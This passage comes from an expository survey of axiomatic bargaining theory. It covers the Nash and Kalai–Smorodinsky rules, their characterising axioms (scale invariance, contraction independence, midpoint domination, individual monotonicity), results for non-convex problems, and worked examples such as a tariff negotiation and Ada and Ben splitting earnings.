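where the weights $w_i$ are non-negative and sum to 1. These rules are scale-invariant for the same reason as before, since rescaling multiplies every weighted product by $a_1^{w_1}\cdots a_n^{w_n}$. Nakada and Nakamura derive them from efficiency, scale invariance, contraction independence and continuity, with a proof based on logarithms that also covers non-convex sets.

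On a straight frontier, person $i$ gets $w_ib_i$. If Ada's weight in the workshop problem is two thirds, she works for six hours and forty minutes of the ten and earns about 67 dollars, while Ben earns about 17. Each person still gets a fixed fraction of what they could achieve, but the fractions are now unequal. A person with a weight of 1 gets everything. The percentage property still holds if each person's percentage change is multiplied by their weight.

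Economists often use the weights to represent bargaining power. According to *Rational Bargaining* (Peitler, 2024), applied economists commonly assume Nash's rule or a generalisation of it when they model negotiations between firms and suppliers over prices, firms and unions over wages, or insurers and hospitals. But the weights can be hard to distinguish from attitudes to risk. In the tariff problem, a cautious candidate with weight $w$ obtains a tariff of $w/(2 - w)$, which is one half if $w$ is two thirds. A risk-neutral candidate obtains the same tariff with equal weights. An observer who knew only the tariff could not tell whether the candidate was cautious and powerful or risk-neutral with ordinary power.

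### Why efficiency comes almost free

Roth showed that Nash did not need to assume efficiency. Replacing it with strict individual rationality, which requires that everyone gain something from the agreement, gives the same rule.

A rule that gave Ada and Ben only 40 dollars each out of their 100 could not satisfy both contraction independence and scale invariance. Multiplying both people's utilities by 0.8 gives a new feasible set, which contains every pair of non-negative numbers that sum to at most 80. This set lies inside the old one and still contains (40, 40), so contraction independence requires the rule to pick (40, 40) again, but scale invariance requires it to pick (32, 32).

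In general, suppose a rule picks $z$ even though some feasible $t$ is at least as good for everyone and better for someone. Rescaling each person's utilities by $z_i/t_i$ moves $t$ to $z$ and leads to the same contradiction. The 80-dollar example uses the same factor for both people, so homogeneity would be enough. Separate factors are needed when only one person could do better. If Ada can get up to 1 and Ben up to 2, regardless of what the other gets, a rule that picks (1, 1) fails because we can halve Ben's utilities and leave Ada's alone. Roth's argument therefore proves strong efficiency, although Nash had assumed only weak efficiency.

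The contradiction disappears if the rule gives people zero gain, because rescaling does not change zero. In 1979 Roth weakened his condition to allow this, requiring only that nobody end up worse off than at the disagreement point. The only rule besides Nash's that then satisfies the axioms is the one that always picks the disagreement point.

In *Characterizing the Nash bargaining solution with continuity and almost no individual rationality*, Nakamura (2023) assumes even less. His feasible sets may include outcomes worse than disagreement, and his rules may pick them. A version of the shrinking argument shows that in a symmetric problem, scale invariance, symmetry and contraction independence leave only three possible outcomes: the best equal outcome, disagreement and the worst equal outcome. Nakamura then adds two requirements that together leave only Nash's rule. First, small changes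 in the feasible set must cause only small changes in the outcome, which excludes rules that pick the worst outcome. Second, at least one person must gain something in at least one problem, which excludes rules that always pick disagreement.

Continuity with respect to the disagreement point also works, but less directly. For two people it does not exclude an "anti-Nash" rule, which maximises the product of people's losses when both can lose. The second requirement excludes that rule too, since nobody gains under it. Nakamura also gives a short proof of a 2018 theorem by Osamu Mori, who did not need continuity but required that at least one person end up above their disagreement utility in every problem.

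Nakamura motivates this work by noting that real bargainers sometimes reach inefficient agreements, or lose part of the gains because conflict delays agreement. But his results do not model such bargaining. A rule that satisfies these axioms must realise all of the gains or fail completely, so it cannot waste a fifth of them, as in Ada and Ben's case. Describing partial waste requires giving up scale invariance or contraction independence.

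### Moulin's proof from the midpoint

In 1983 Hervé Moulin gave an even shorter derivation of Nash's rule, using only two axioms, contraction independence and midpoint domination. Rachmilevitch considers this derivation probably the simplest and most elegant. Midpoint domination, which Joel Sobel introduced in 1981, guarantees each person $i$ at least $b_i/n$, where $n$ is the number of people.

Nash's rule satisfies midpoint domination because of the triangle in Nash's proof. For two people, the triangle contains the feasible set, and each person's maximum in the triangle is $2x_i^*$. Their maximum in the feasible set, $b_i$, cannot be larger than that, so $x_i^*$ is at least $b_i/2$.

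To show that no other rule satisfies both axioms, we can apply any rule that satisfies them to the triangle with corners at (0, 0), $(2x_1^*, 0)$ and $(0, 2x_2^*)$. Midpoint domination requires each person to get at least half of their maximum there, and only the midpoint $(x_1^*, x_2^*)$ achieves this. The original feasible set lies inside the triangle and contains the midpoint, so by contraction independence the rule must pick the midpoint there too. The proof does not assume scale invariance, symmetry or efficiency, because midpoint domination takes their place.

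Nash's rule guarantees person $i$ at least $b_i/n$, which is $1/n$ of the most utility they could achieve. In the tariff problem both shares exceed one half, but in other two-person problems one person can get only half of their achievable utility while the other gets all of theirs.

A lottery over who may dictate the agreement is worth more than $b_i/n$ if the losers still get something. De Clippel examines the feasible set with corners at (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 0), where person 2 can never get more than person 1. Nash's rule picks (1, 1). If person 1 dictates, the outcome is (2, 0), and if person 2 dictates, it is (1, 1). Person 1 would therefore prefer a coin toss over who dictates, which gives them 1.5 on average, to Nash's outcome. To exclude such cases, de Clippel assumes that people can always transfer utility to each other above the disagreement point, though not necessarily one for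 one.

With that assumption, he shows that another axiom can replace contraction independence in Moulin's theorem. This axiom says that if a rule picks $x$, it must still pick $x$ after the disagreement point moves part of the way towards $x$. As the disagreement point comes close to $x$, the people can reach only a short, almost straight stretch of frontier around $x$. Midpoint domination then forces $x$ to be the midpoint of that stretch, which is true only of Nash's outcome. For more than two people, the proof requires a frontier without kinks.

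People who reject contraction independence may accept this axiom instead, but supporters of equal shares have reason to reject both. In the tariff problem, the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule sets the tariff at 38.2 per cent. If the candidate and the Union first secure half of that outcome and then apply the rule to the rest, the tariff falls to about 36.0 per cent.

Midpoint domination alone does not favour Nash's rule. *Axiomatic bargaining theory* (2025) combines it with symmetry, weak efficiency, superadditivity and a restricted form of monotonicity to derive a rule that gives each person $b_i/n$ and divides what remains equally. This rule depends on the units of utility. In the tariff problem it gives both sides 0.618, but if we multiply the candidate's utility by 10, the outcome becomes about (5.23, 0.727) and the tariff drops to about 27 per cent.

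### Should lost options matter?

Contraction independence has attracted more criticism than Nash's other axioms. R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa objected to it in 1957, and *Reconsidering Conflict and Cooperation* recounts one of their examples. In the simplest version, the feasible set is a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (10, 0) and (0, 100), and Nash's rule picks the midpoint, (5, 50). If every outcome that gives person 2 more than 50 is removed, Nash's rule still picks (5, 50). Person 2 now gets their maximum achievable utility instead of half of it, while person 1 still gets half of theirs. Person 2 could complain that they should have received more in the first problem, where their maximum was twice as high.

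After normalisation, the second problem is the one in which Steinerberger found the greatest distance between Nash's rule and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule picks about (6.67, 33.3), which gives each person two thirds of their maximum. The example shows a conflict between two ideas of proportionality. If a rule satisfies contraction independence, its choice cannot change when someone's achievable utility falls, as long as that choice remains feasible. *Weak independence of irrelevant alternatives* (2025) objects that the axiom prevents rules from reflecting shifts in bargaining power.

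A related complaint is that new options can hurt a player they appear to favour. Kapeller and Steinerberger (2017), in *Stability, Fairness and Random Walks in the Bargaining Problem*, illustrate this with two feasible sets, one inside the other. Nash's rule picks (0.7, 0.7) in the smaller set and (0.8, 0.65) in the larger, so the second player gets less when the set grows. Individual monotonicity rules out such losses.

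Nash offered an argument for the axiom in 1950. Suppose two rational people would agree on $x$ if every outcome in the larger set were available. They should then also be willing to make the less restrictive agreement to rule out everything outside a smaller set that contains $x$. This leaves them with the smaller problem, so $x$ should be its solution too. The argument is persuasive when people rule out options because they have already settled on $x$, but less so when an outsider removes the options before bargaining begins, since person 2 may then have lost the alternatives that made person 1 willing to concede 50.

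*On the axiomatic theory of bargaining* notes that Nash himself had misgivings about the axiom by 1953. The blog post *Independence and Implementation* (2011) reproduces an extract from Thomson's introduction to the field, in which he gives what he regards as Nash's main defence. The argument is that, in practice, people rarely know exactly which agreements are possible, and a proposed compromise competes only with similar ones, so removing distant outcomes should have no effect. This supports the axiom where the limits of the feasible set are vague, but it has little force if both sides know that person 2 could have had 100 and now cannot.

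The defence from consistency is stronger. In the example, the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule picks (5, 50) from the triangle and (6.67, 33.3) from the smaller set, even though both sets contain both outcomes. An arbitrator who follows it must rank the first outcome above the second in one case and below it in the other. Contraction independence forbids such reversals. Nakada and Nakamura show that an efficient and continuous rule satisfies contraction independence if and only if it always chooses the best available outcome according to a ranking that does not depend on the feasible set. If the rule is also scale-invariant, it must rank outcomes by their Nash products, possibly with weights.

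A supporter of equal shares can reply that the outcomes have changed in the way that matters, since 50 is half of the most person 2 could get in one problem and all of it in the other. The disagreement is then about whether an outcome's fairness depends on the alternatives to it. Consistency also matters more for an arbitrator than for a prediction of how people bargain, because two people with opposed interests share no ranking of outcomes for their choices to be consistent with.

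Economists may not have needed to settle the dispute before using the rule. Thomson, whom Kapeller and Steinerberger quote, thinks most economists adopted it because it is easy to calculate rather than because of its axioms.

Even for an arbitrator, Nash's rule is not fully consistent. Peitler imagines an arbitrator who must give an indivisible item to one of two people. Nash's rule recommends a coin toss, so the arbitrator must strictly prefer the toss to giving the item to either person. But under von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory, the value of a toss is the average of the values of its two results, and an average cannot exceed both. The single ranking behind Nash's rule therefore violates the theory used to derive the utilities.

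Many people think the toss is fairer and would rather give up the theory in this case. Peitler responds that much of the toss's appeal comes from things the example should exclude, such as the loser's satisfaction at having had a chance, or protection against a biased arbitrator. He also cites the American Arbitration Association, which reports that its arbitrators decide clearly in favour of one party in over 94.5 per cent of cases. Those cases offer little support because one party to a legal dispute usually has the better claim, whereas Peitler's two people have equal claims.

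## Nash's rule when agreements cannot be randomised

A coin toss can settle who gets an indivisible item only if both people can agree to a lottery and will stand by the result. Without lotteries, the feasible set may not be convex, and several outcomes may share the largest Nash product.

Conley and Wilkie (1989), in *The Bargaining Problem Without Convexity*, describe a lottery that many people would refuse to call fair, in which two free people toss a coin to decide which of them will become the other's slave. Both may prefer the toss to staying as they are, and it gives them equal expected utilities. But the loser is worse off than without any agreement, and will back out unless a binding contract prevents it. Allowing such settlements means judging fairness by people's prospects before the lottery and ignoring what they end up with.

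Feasible sets can be non-convex for other reasons too. Xu and Yoshihara cite Bishop's 1960 work on two firms that share a market. If the firms have different marginal costs and cannot pay each other, the set of profit pairs they can reach need not be convex.

The usual argument for scale invariance derives utilities from choices between lotteries, so whether it applies depends on why the set is dented. It still works if people have consistent preferences over lotteries but cannot choose one as their agreement. If their preferences do not follow the averaging formula, the axiom needs another defence, and Xu and Yoshihara offer two. One is that the unit of utility may be arbitrary however we measure it. The other draws on Ronald Dworkin's view that people are responsible for their own tastes. Someone who develops expensive tastes, and now gets half as much utility from every bundle of goods,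 would have no claim to a different bundle.

### Two outcomes with the same product

Suppose Ada and Ben can reach utilities of (4, 1) or (2, 2) and can discard utility, but cannot draw lots. The feasible set is everything at or below one of these points. The product of their utilities is 4 at both points, so Nash's rule picks both.

Efficiency, anonymity and scale invariance together imply this result. Doubling Ben's utilities turns the points into (4, 2) and (2, 4), which makes the set symmetric. These are the only strongly efficient points in the set, so a strongly efficient rule must pick at least one of them, and by anonymity it must pick the other too. By scale invariance, it must then pick both (4, 1) and (2, 2) in the original units.

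The rule does not favour (2, 2) for giving Ada and Ben equal numbers, because the equality disappears when we change Ben's unit. The shares do not favour it either, since Ada gets all of her achievable utility and Ben gets half of his at (4, 1), and the reverse happens at (2, 2). The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule equalises the shares by picking (2, 1), even though (4, 1) would give Ada twice as much and Ben the same.

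Shares also explain how Nash's rule chooses when the products differ. Suppose there are only two outcomes to choose between, $x$, which Ada prefers, and $y$, which Ben prefers. Then Ada's maximum is $x_1$ and Ben's is $y_2$, and

$$x_1x_2 > y_1y_2 \quad\text{means the same as}\quad \frac{x_2}{y_2} > \frac{y_1}{x_1}.$$

The left-hand ratio is the share of his maximum that Ben gets at Ada's preferred outcome, and the right-hand ratio is the share of her maximum that Ada gets at Ben's. Nash's rule therefore picks the preferred outcome that leaves the other person with the larger share of their maximum. If Ben's preferred outcome were (2, 3) instead of (2, 2), he would get a third of his maximum at (4, 1), while Ada would get half of hers at (2, 3), so the rule would pick (2, 3).

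### From pairs to all feasible sets

Xu and Yoshihara proved that Nash's rule is the only one that satisfies strong efficiency, anonymity, scale invariance and contraction independence on all closed, bounded and comprehensive sets, convex or not. In this setting, the rule picks every outcome with the largest product of utility gains.

The proof begins with pairs of outcomes. We have seen that two outcomes with equal products must tie. Now compare (4, 1) with (2, 1.5), whose product is 3. If we raise the second outcome to (2, 2), the products are equal and the rule picks both. Lowering it back to (2, 1.5) shrinks the feasible set, and only (4, 1) of the two chosen outcomes remains feasible. By contraction independence, the rule must pick (4, 1) alone. The same argument shows that the rule picks the outcome with the larger product in every such pair.

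Now suppose the rule picks $x$ from a feasible set that also contains an outcome $y$ with a larger product. If we shrink the set to everything at or below $x$ or $y$, contraction independence requires the rule to keep $x$, but we have just shown that it must pick $y$ alone. So the rule picks only outcomes with the largest product. It must also pick all of them, because if it left one out, it would still leave that outcome out when we shrink the set to that outcome and a chosen one, and we know it must then pick both.

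Larger groups require one more step. For example, (4, 1, 1) and (1, 2, 2) both have product 4. Doubling the third person's utilities gives (4, 1, 2) and (1, 2, 4), which contain the same numbers in a different order. We can always find scaling factors that do this when two positive outcomes have the same product. The set of everything at or below the two rescaled points is not symmetric, so the proof adds the other four orderings of 1, 2 and 4. By efficiency and anonymity, the rule picks all six points from the larger set. By contraction independence, it then picks both (4, 1, 2) and (1, 2, 4) from the smaller one.

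None of the four axioms is redundant. For example, the rule that maximises the sum of utilities satisfies all of them except scale invariance. It picks only (4, 1) in the original two-point problem, but picks both outcomes after we double Ben's utilities.

Kaneko (1980), in *An extension of the Nash bargaining problem*, had already extended Nash's rule to non-convex sets, but his characterisation also assumed continuity, which Xu and Yoshihara's proof makes unnecessary. Continuity does matter without anonymity, however. *Rationality and Solutions to Nonconvex Bargaining Problems* (Xu and Yoshihara, 2011) describes a rule that breaks ties between Nash's outcomes in favour of person 1. This rule satisfies the other three axioms, but a small change in the available outcomes can cause a large change in its choice. It picks Ben's preferred outcome when that is (2, 2.01), but switches to (4, 1)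 when Ben's preferred outcome is (2, 2).

### Insisting on a single outcome

People can carry out only one agreement, so they naturally want a rule that selects only one. Mariotti reports in *Fair Bargains* that no single-valued rule satisfies all of Nash's axioms on these sets, even if the efficiency axiom is relaxed to weak efficiency.

The doubled version of the two-point problem shows why. Its feasible set is every point at or below (4, 2) or (2, 4). A single-valued, symmetric and weakly efficient rule must pick (2, 2) from this set. The rectangle of points at or below (4, 2) lies inside the set and contains (2, 2), so by contraction independence the rule must also pick (2, 2) from the rectangle. But the rectangle can be rescaled into a square, where symmetry and weak efficiency select the top corner. Scale invariance therefore requires the rule to pick (4, 2) from the rectangle, which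 contradicts the choice of (2, 2).

Zhou (1997), in *The Nash Bargaining Theory with Non-Convex Problems*, keeps the single outcome and drops anonymity. As Xu and Yoshihara state his theorem, any single-valued rule that satisfies three conditions always picks an outcome with the largest weighted Nash product, for some fixed list of weights. The conditions are that the rule satisfies contraction independence, that everyone gains from the agreement, and that scale invariance holds for convex sets, though not necessarily for others.

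Such a rule must still break ties, and it has few ways to do so. Suppose the weights are equal and the best outcomes are (3, 12), (6, 6) and (12, 3), all with product 36. Doubling the first person's utilities and halving the second's turns (3, 12) into (6, 6), and (6, 6) into (12, 3). A scale-invariant rule that picks (6, 6) over (3, 12) must therefore pick (12, 3) over (6, 6). Since the rule cannot pick (6, 6) from both pairs, contraction independence prevents it from picking (6, 6) from all three outcomes. Xu and Yoshihara report that Qin, Tan and Wong proved in 2017 that, with equal weights, only two such rules exist for two people. One always breaks ties in favour of person 1 and the other in favour of person 2.

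Someone who cares about fairness would probably prefer (6, 6). Xu and Yoshihara (2011), in *Proportional Nash solutions*, propose measuring each person's payoff as a share of their maximum and choosing, among the tied outcomes, the one whose smallest share is largest. Each person's maximum here is 12, so the smallest share is a half at (6, 6) and a quarter at (12, 3) and (3, 12), and the rule picks (6, 6). However, the rule violates contraction independence. If (12, 3) is removed, the first person's maximum falls to 6 and the smallest share is a half at both remaining outcomes, so the rule now also picks (3, 12), which it had rejected. The rule also doesn't always select a single outcome. For example, it leaves (4, 1) and (2, 2) tied.

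Conley and Wilkie keep the single outcome and symmetry but require only weak efficiency. Their rule draws a straight line from the disagreement point to the outcome that Nash's rule would pick if lotteries were available, and selects the last feasible outcome on that line. In the two-point problem, lotteries would add the line between (4, 1) and (2, 2), and Nash's rule would pick its midpoint, (3, 1.5). The last feasible point on the line from disagreement to (3, 1.5) is (2, 1).

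The waste can be much greater. In one of Xu and Yoshihara's examples, the feasible set consists of everything at or below (1, 36), (2, 18) or (36, 1). With lotteries, Nash's rule would pick (18.5, 18.5), so Conley and Wilkie's rule picks (2, 2), even though (2, 18) would give the second person nine times as much without making the first worse off.

In return, the outcome changes continuously with the feasible set. Conley and Wilkie also replace contraction independence with an axiom they call ethical monotonicity. Under this axiom, nobody may gain when the feasible set shrinks, provided that lotteries over what remains could still produce the outcome the rule would have picked from the old set with lotteries. Conley and Wilkie argue that lotteries are part of people's bargaining opportunities even when they are unacceptable as settlements. That might justify using lotteries as a benchmark,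 but it is a weak reason to deny the second person 16 units of utility that nobody else could have.

### The proof by logarithms

Nakada and Nakamura give a different proof, which shows more directly what scale invariance contributes. They consider only agreements that give everyone positive utility.

Contraction independence, together with efficiency and continuity, produces a ranking of outcomes. In this ranking, $x$ is at least as good as $y$ if the rule picks $x$ from the set of all outcomes at or below $x$ or $y$. Efficiency guarantees that we can compare any two outcomes this way, and contraction independence guarantees that the comparisons contain no cycles.

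We now replace each utility with its logarithm. In base 2, (4, 1) becomes (2, 0) and (2, 2) becomes (1, 1), so one unit is one doubling. Multiplying a person's utilities by a factor adds a constant to their logarithms. Scale invariance therefore means that adding the same list of numbers to the logarithms of two outcomes doesn't change their ranking, so the ranking of $x$ and $y$ can depend only on the difference $\log y - \log x$. Moving from (4, 1) to (2, 2) gives the difference (−1, 1), because Ada loses one doubling and Ben gains one.

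Let $A$ be the set of differences that count as improvements. Two improvements in a row make an improvement, so if $A$ contains two lists, it also contains their sum. It contains every list in which everyone gains and none in which nobody gains. A separation theorem from geometry then provides non-negative weights $w_i$, summing to 1, for which the weighted sum of every improvement is positive. Since every change is an improvement, the reverse of one, or a tie, the improvements are exactly the changes with

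$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i(\log y_i - \log x_i) > 0.$$

This is equivalent to $y$ having a larger weighted Nash product than $x$. Anonymity makes the weights equal. For example, in the symmetric set of all points at or below (2, 1) or (1, 2), the rule must pick both (2, 1) and (1, 2), so a doubling must count equally for both people.

With equal weights, a doubling for one person exactly offsets a halving for another, whether the doubling is from 1 to 2 or from 1,000 to 2,000. This proportionality still holds in dented sets, although the earlier result about percentage gains does not. No feasible move away from a Nash outcome can produce more doublings than halvings in total.

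Logarithms also show that a non-convex feasible set can have a single point with the largest product. Qin, Shi and Tan (2015), in *Nash bargaining for log-convex problems*, prove that Nash's axioms determine a unique single-valued rule, up to the choice of weights, exactly when the problems are log-convex, which roughly means that the feasible set becomes convex when we take logarithms. For example, the set of points with $\sqrt{x_1} + \sqrt{x_2} \le 1$ is not convex, but (¼, ¼) is the only point with the largest product.

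### Coarse Nash rules

Most critics of contraction independence object to its requirement that chosen outcomes stay chosen when the feasible set shrinks. Nakada and Nakamura question its other requirement, that no previously rejected outcome becomes chosen.

Suppose a committee cannot decide between an equal outcome, (2, 2), and an unequal one with a larger total, (9, 1), so it accepts both. Then (3, 3) becomes feasible. This is better for everyone than (2, 2) but has a smaller total than (9, 1), so the committee might reasonably accept (3, 3) and (9, 1) and drop (2, 2). Contraction independence forbids this, because if the committee accepts (9, 1) but not (2, 2) from the larger set, it should have accepted (9, 1) alone from the smaller one.

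Nakada and Nakamura replace the axiom with two weaker ones. Under the first, if an outcome is available in two feasible sets, the rule picks it from their union exactly when it picks it from each:

$$F(S) \cap F(T) = F(S \cup T) \cap S \cap T.$$

The second requires that when a set grows without adding anything the rule would pick, everything the rule picked before stays chosen. They prove that a rule satisfies these two axioms, scale invariance, continuity and a form of weak efficiency if and only if it is a coarse Nash rule. Such a rule has an improving set $A$ and picks $x$ whenever no feasible $y$ puts $\log y - \log x$ in $A$. As before, $A$ must contain every list in which everyone gains, no list in which nobody gains, and the sum of any two of its members. It must also be open, so that a slightly smaller improvement still counts, but it no longer has to settle every comparison.

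One such rule rejects an outcome only if a feasible alternative is better for everyone or has a product more than 10 per cent larger. If the best outcomes are (4, 1) and (2, 2.1), with products 4 and 4.2, the rule picks both. If (1, 4.5) is also feasible, with product 4.5, the rule drops (4, 1) but keeps (2, 2.1), so the two choices together violate contraction independence.

Another version of the rule is for cases where people disagree about bargaining power. It rejects an outcome only if some alternative has a larger weighted product of utilities for every list of weights being considered. If Ada's weight could be anything from one third to two thirds, an alternative that halves her utility must more than quadruple Ben's to displace (4, 1).

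Every anonymous coarse rule picks all of Nash's outcomes, possibly along with others. Suppose that, in a group of two, halving one person's utility and raising the other's by 41 per cent counted as an improvement. By anonymity, so would the same change with the roles reversed. Together, the two changes would multiply each person's utility by about 0.7, so two improvements would leave both people worse off. In general, a change can count as an improvement only if it increases the Nash product.

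The weaker axioms therefore still favour Nash's outcomes, but they do not determine how many other outcomes the rule should allow. At one extreme, the rule allows every weakly efficient outcome, so it no longer guarantees anyone a reasonable share of what they could achieve.

### Fairness when the right units are unknown

Mariotti replaces contraction independence with a principle of fairness named after Patrick Suppes and Amartya Sen. It rules out an outcome if some feasible alternative would be better for everyone, either as it stands or after people swap places. For example, it rules out (4, 1) if (2, 5) is feasible, because the mirror image (5, 2) is better than (4, 1) for both people. The principle is weak enough to allow both maximising the sum of utilities and equalising them.

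The principle compares one person's utility with another's, which a scale-invariant rule never does. Mariotti reconciles the two by imagining an arbitrator who believes that these comparisons have true answers but cannot discover them. He quotes Jon Elster and John Roemer, who liken such comparisons to asking whether it was raining when Caesar crossed the Rubicon. The arbitrator wants to avoid outcomes that would prove unjust if someone revealed the right units for comparing utilities.

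Suppose the arbitrator picks (4, 1) when (2, 3) is available. In the given units this does not violate the principle, since the mirror image of (2, 3) is (3, 2), which is worse for Ada than (4, 1). But if the right units make Ben's numbers one and a half times as large, the outcomes are (4, 1.5) and (2, 4.5). The mirror image of the second is (4.5, 2), which is better for both than (4, 1.5).

If a feasible outcome has a larger product than the chosen one, the choice violates the Suppes–Sen principle in some units. An outcome with the largest product satisfies the principle in all units, because swapping places does not change a product, rescaling does not change which product is larger, and an outcome that is better for everyone has a larger product. On convex sets, Nash's rule is therefore the only one that satisfies both scale invariance and the Suppes–Sen principle. On non-convex sets,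 including finite ones, a rule satisfies both exactly when it picks only outcomes with the largest product. It need not pick all of them, because Mariotti does not assume anonymity. In the two-point problem, it may pick (4, 1), (2, 2) or both.

Equal shares do not give the same protection. In one of Mariotti's examples, the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule picks about (0.779, 0.692) when (0.725, 0.8) is feasible. Swapping the two numbers in the second outcome gives (0.8, 0.725), which is better for both people than the rule's choice.

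Unlike contraction independence, the Suppes–Sen principle applies to one feasible set at a time, so people who think lost options matter can still accept it. They might object that an outcome's mirror image may not be feasible. Mariotti replies that his theorem still holds if the part about swapping places applies only when the chosen outcome's mirror image is feasible.

The argument depends on how little the arbitrator knows about the right units. In the example, (4, 1) is unjust only if converting to the right units multiplies Ben's numbers, relative to Ada's, by a factor between 4/3 and 2. An arbitrator who knew the given units were accurate to within 10 per cent could pick (4, 1) without violating the principle. Mariotti's case for Nash's rule is therefore strongest for someone who thinks utilities are comparable but has no idea how to compare them.

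## The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule: equal shares of what each could achieve

Nash's rule can give one person all of their achievable utility and another person only half of theirs. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives everyone the same share in every problem and makes that share as large as possible. To find its outcome, we draw a straight line from disagreement to the point $b(X)$, where everyone would have their achievable utility, and take the last feasible point on the line:

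$$F(X) = s\,b(X), \qquad s = \max\{t : t\,b(X) \in X\}.$$

Person $i$ gets $s\,b_i$, so people's utilities are always proportional to what they could achieve. Other standard rules guarantee this only in special cases, such as problems that rescaling can make symmetric. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule is the only weakly efficient rule that gives equal shares in every problem, because everyone would prefer a larger equal share if one were feasible. It is scale-invariant because rescaling leaves every share unchanged.

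Howard Raiffa proposed the rule in 1953 as a way for an impartial arbitrator to settle two-person disputes. Roth notes in *An Impossibility Result Concerning n-Person Bargaining Games* (1979) that Crott also proposed it in 1971, based on experiments, and that Butrim attributed it to the Russian game theorist Germeier. The rule is usually named after Kalai and Smorodinsky, who derived it in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (1975) from axioms meant to describe how players behave.

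In the tariff negotiation with the risk-averse candidate, each side can achieve a utility of at most 1, so the line is $x_1 = x_2$. It meets the frontier where $x = 1 - x^2$, which gives $x = (\sqrt5 - 1)/2$. The outcome is about (0.618, 0.618), at a tariff of 38.2 per cent. If we multiply the candidate's utility by 10, the line runs towards (10, 1) and meets the new frontier, $x_2 = 1 - (x_1/10)^2$, at about (6.18, 0.618). The tariff is still 38.2 per cent, compared with one third under Nash's rule.

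A risk-neutral candidate would have got a tariff of one half. The cautious candidate gets less because low tariffs already give it most of its utility. Kıbrıs cites a 1981 result by Kihlstrom, Roth and Schmeidler that under both this rule and Nash's, people in two-person bargaining do better when their opponent is more risk-averse. The candidate therefore has a reason to hide its caution, since it would get the tariff of one half if it convinced an arbitrator that it was risk-neutral. It would gain nothing by claiming that every outcome is worth ten times as much to it, because the rule is scale-invariant.

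### When better options leave someone worse off

Suppose Ada and Ben can run a joint project in three ways, and can draw lots to choose among the three. The first gives each 75, the second gives Ada 100 and Ben nothing, and the third does the reverse. Nash's rule picks (75, 75). Then a fourth way becomes available that gives Ada 100 and Ben 70. For any positive amount Ada receives, the most Ben can get is now higher. Yet Nash's rule switches to (100, 70), so Ben loses 5.

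A supporter of Nash's rule can answer that Ada gains 33 per cent while Ben loses less than 7. But it is odd that Ben should lose anything from a change that only improved what he could get. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives each of them about 76.9, through a lottery that selects the new option with 77 per cent probability and Ben's favourite otherwise. Compared with (100, 70), Ada gets 23 per cent less utility and Ben gets 10 per cent more.

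Kalai and Smorodinsky's axiom of individual monotonicity excludes losses like Ben's, and their rule satisfies it. Suppose the feasible set grows but nobody except Ben can achieve more than before. If Ben got less, his share would fall, since the most he can achieve has not dropped. Everyone else's share would fall with it, so everyone would be worse off than at the old outcome. But the old outcome is still feasible, so the rule would not choose such a point.

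The axiom allows Ada to lose when the improvement favours Ben. Suppose Ben's favourite of the original three options gives him 150 instead of 100, and still gives Ada nothing. Nash's rule stays at (75, 75), but the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule moves to (60, 90). Ada loses a fifth of her utility because Ben's best possible outcome has improved.

Whether this is a flaw depends on what the rule is for. *Bargaining, Conditional Consistency, and Weighted Lexicographic Kalai-Smorodinsky Solutions* (Driesen 2016) follows Luce and Raiffa in treating achievable utilities as aspirations that affect how people negotiate. Ben will plausibly hold out for more if he can hope for 150. An arbitrator needs a different reason to give Ben more, because it is not obvious why he should deserve more when an outcome that leaves Ada with nothing becomes better for him. Nakamura's argument from responsibility provides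 a reason, but only where Ben's effort produced the improvement.

The settlement also depends on which outcomes count as achievable. Kıbrıs reports that Kalai and Rosenthal studied a variant in 1978 that takes each person's maximum over all outcomes, including those that someone else would reject in favour of disagreement. Under this variant, an outcome that gave Ben 300 but left Ada worse off than disagreement would shift the settlement towards Ben, even though Ada would reject it.

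### The two-person theorem

Kalai and Smorodinsky proved that, on convex two-person problems, their rule is the only single-valued one that satisfies weak efficiency, symmetry, scale invariance and individual monotonicity. Their proof places a smaller symmetric set inside the problem, whereas Nash's places the problem inside a larger symmetric set.

Let $F$ be any rule that satisfies the four axioms. By scale invariance, we can normalise the problem so that each person's maximum achievable utility is 1. The Kalai–Smorodinsky outcome is then $(s, s)$, where $s$ is the largest feasible equal share. The set with corners at (0, 0), (1, 0), $(s, s)$ and (0, 1) lies inside the feasible set, because its corners are feasible and the feasible set is convex. In the tariff problem, this smaller set is a kite with its far corner at (0.618, 0.618).

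The kite is symmetric, so symmetry and weak efficiency require $F$ to pick $(s, s)$ from it. Each person's achievable utility is 1 in both the kite and the full problem, so individual monotonicity requires $F$ to give each of them at least $s$ in the full problem.

Neither person can get more than $s$ either. This is clear if $s$ is 1. If $s$ is smaller, suppose some feasible point gave person 1 more than $s$ and person 2 at least $s$. A lottery that yields (0, 1) with a small enough probability, and that point otherwise, would then give both people more than $s$. A larger equal share would therefore be feasible, which contradicts the definition of $s$. The same argument works with the roles reversed. So $F$ must pick $(s, s)$, and converting back to the original units gives the Kalai–Smorodinsky outcome.

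The proof compares only two sets, and each person's achievable utility is the same in both. As Kıbrıs reports, Roth observed that a weaker axiom, restricted monotonicity, is therefore enough. It requires that nobody lose when the feasible set grows and everyone's achievable utility stays the same. Nash's rule violates even this axiom, since Ada and Ben could each get at most 100 both before and after the fourth way of running the project appeared. The Perles–Maschler rule violates it too.

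### Rules between Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky

A standard rule cannot satisfy both contraction independence and individual monotonicity, because the first leads to Nash's rule and the second to the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule. As a compromise, Rachmilevitch requires that each person get at least the smaller of the amounts the two rules would give them. In the tariff problem, the candidate must then get at least 0.577 and the Union at least 0.618, so the tariff must lie between 33.3 and 38.2 per cent. Raiffa's repeated midpoint, at about (0.608, 0.630), meets both minimums, but the Perles–Maschler outcome, at about (0.630, 0.603), gives the Union too little.

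Rachmilevitch calls this property robustness and derives it from a weaker idea. When Ada and Ben divide 100 dollars and Ada may take no more than 60, the split stays even under contraction independence, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives Ada 37.50 and Ben 62.50. A compromise rule might give Ada something between 37.50 and 50. More generally, suppose a rule agrees with the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule in a problem, and some options other than the agreed outcome are then removed. Rachmilevitch requires the rule's new outcome to lie between the old outcome and the new Kalai–Smorodinsky outcome. A rule that meets this requirement is robust if it also picks the midpoint on triangles and ignores outcomes that are worse than disagreement for someone.

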